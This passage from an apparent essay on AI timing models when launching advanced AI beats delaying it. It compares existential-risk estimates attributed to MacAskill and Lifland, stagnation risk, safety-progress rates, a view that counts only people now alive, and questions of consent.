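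If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, a 15% risk after a ten-year delay implies a risk of about 41% without the delay. That is close to Lifland's 44% from 2022, though the match depends on the assumed rate. Under the formula, with Lifland's stagnation figures, it would be best to wait another 18 years after 2040. Launching at 15% risk makes sense only if something outside the basic formula limits the delay, such as a treaty that would collapse or a growing danger that the pause never ends.

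A ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points on MacAskill's original inputs and raises it by 25 points on Lifland's. But the loss on MacAskill's inputs assumes that the delay leaves the world exposed to stagnation, and the proposed delay probably would not. It pauses AI in the mid-2030s at the level of systems that outperform top human experts, and in its scenario the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33. Without the risk of stagnation, a ten-year delay raises the chance of survival by almost five points even on MacAskill's inputs.

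So the stagnation objection largely doesn't apply to a delay that comes after AI has taken over most research. But AI systems that capable may already be dangerous, in which case part of the risk would come before the ten-year pause, and the pause couldn't remove it.

Even if a 28-year delay is best on Lifland's inputs, it may not be achievable. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland says they tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment took more than a two- or three-month slowdown, but struggled to find a realistic one because the necessary politics were so hard to imagine. On his 2022 inputs, a three-month pause raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point.

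A 5–20% chance of gaining 25 points is worth 1.3 to 5 points on average, so pursuing that chance could be a better use of political effort than pursuing a certain three-month pause. That comparison leaves out the harm a failed campaign might do, and it assumes that campaigners must choose between the two.

### Counting only the living

In Bostrom's model for people now alive, the break-even risk is about 19% if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. At MacAskill's estimate of 9%, launching now is best for them, and it would still be best if his estimate doubled. At Lifland's 44%, the best delay is about eight years.

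Changing the moral aim from humanity's survival to the good of people now alive therefore reverses the answer under MacAskill's estimate of AI risk and shortens the delay by 20 years under Lifland's. The resulting eight-year delay is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16%, compared with 38% for the longer delay.

A second change can also reverse Lifland's answer. If safety work removes less than about 3% of the risk each year, people who count only the living should accept his 44% risk and launch immediately. Slow safety progress of 1% a year and this narrower moral view reverse his answer only in combination.

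### What each side has to believe

Launching now is best when h, the yearly loss from waiting, is at least λr/(1−r). The table gives this threshold.

| AI risk now | Safety work removes 2% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

Background risk alone causes a loss of about 0.01% to 0.1% a year. MacAskill's thousand-year stagnation raises the higher figure to 0.7%, and an endless stagnation at his rate raises it to just over 1%. Anyone who wants to launch now because of stagnation, and who cares mainly about humanity's survival, therefore has to believe either that the AI risk is below about 10% or that safety work removes much less than a tenth of it each year. If safety work removes 2% of the risk each year, endless stagnation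 would justify launching at a risk of up to 34%.

Even then, an accelerationist has to explain why stagnation would start soon and why people would not lift the delay when it did. This is very difficult if AI risk is high. With Lifland's 44% risk estimate and a safety rate of 10%, the accelerationist's case requires stagnation to begin at a rate of almost 8% a year, even if every stagnation ended in catastrophe. At that rate, stagnation would be more likely than not to begin within ten years, and the evidence about falling birth rates does not support a rate close to that.

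People who count only those alive today can argue for speed without appealing to stagnation. Their argument requires an AI risk below about 19% if safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and it requires AI to extend most people's lives. A strong time preference can also support an early launch, especially if AI would quickly make life much better. Barnett argues roughly this way but doesn't rely on time preference.

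The case for delay requires an AI risk above break-even, safety work that substantially reduces that risk during the delay, and a delay that is likely to end. If the risk is 20%, Lifland's stagnation figures and a 10% safety rate give a best delay of 20 years. That delay is worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 13%. The case doesn't require stagnation to be unlikely, because MacAskill's stagnation figures still give a best delay of 11 years at the same AI risk.

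The case for delay also doesn't need extreme pessimism. If Lifland raised his estimate of AI risk from 44% to 77%, which is still below the estimate Soares gave in his review of Carlsmith's report, the best delay would grow by less than six years. An advocate of delay would usually gain more by showing that safety work can succeed and that the delay will end than by arguing that doom is nearly certain.

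### Consent and the duty not to impose risk

Some people would reject the calculation whatever the numbers, perhaps because they think nobody has the right to expose everyone else to a serious risk of death without consent, even if doing so improves humanity's overall chances. Kokotajlo describes the ten-year delay as "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Someone who believes in an absolute duty not to impose such risks can accept his 15% and still reject the launch in 2040.

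The formula can show what such a duty might lead to, but not whether people have it. If nobody may launch AI until its risk is down to 1%, Lifland's inputs imply a wait of 38 years, which lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point compared with the best delay. MacAskill's inputs imply a wait of 22 years and a loss of more than six points. Someone who accepts the duty might find the six-point loss acceptable or take it as a reason to doubt the duty.

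The formula can include a milder view, that causing a catastrophe by launching AI is worse than failing to prevent one by waiting. If someone counts a catastrophe from AI as twice as bad as one from another cause, the best delay at a 10% safety rate grows by about seven years, provided waiting was already worthwhile.

Consent is also a problem for delay. A woman dying of a disease that AI might cure has not agreed to wait 28 years, just as a healthy man of twenty has not agreed to the launch. Whether these wrongs are equal depends on whether preventing a rescue is as bad as endangering someone, and perhaps on whether the people affected had a vote. Two launches with the same date and risk can differ in whether there was a vote.
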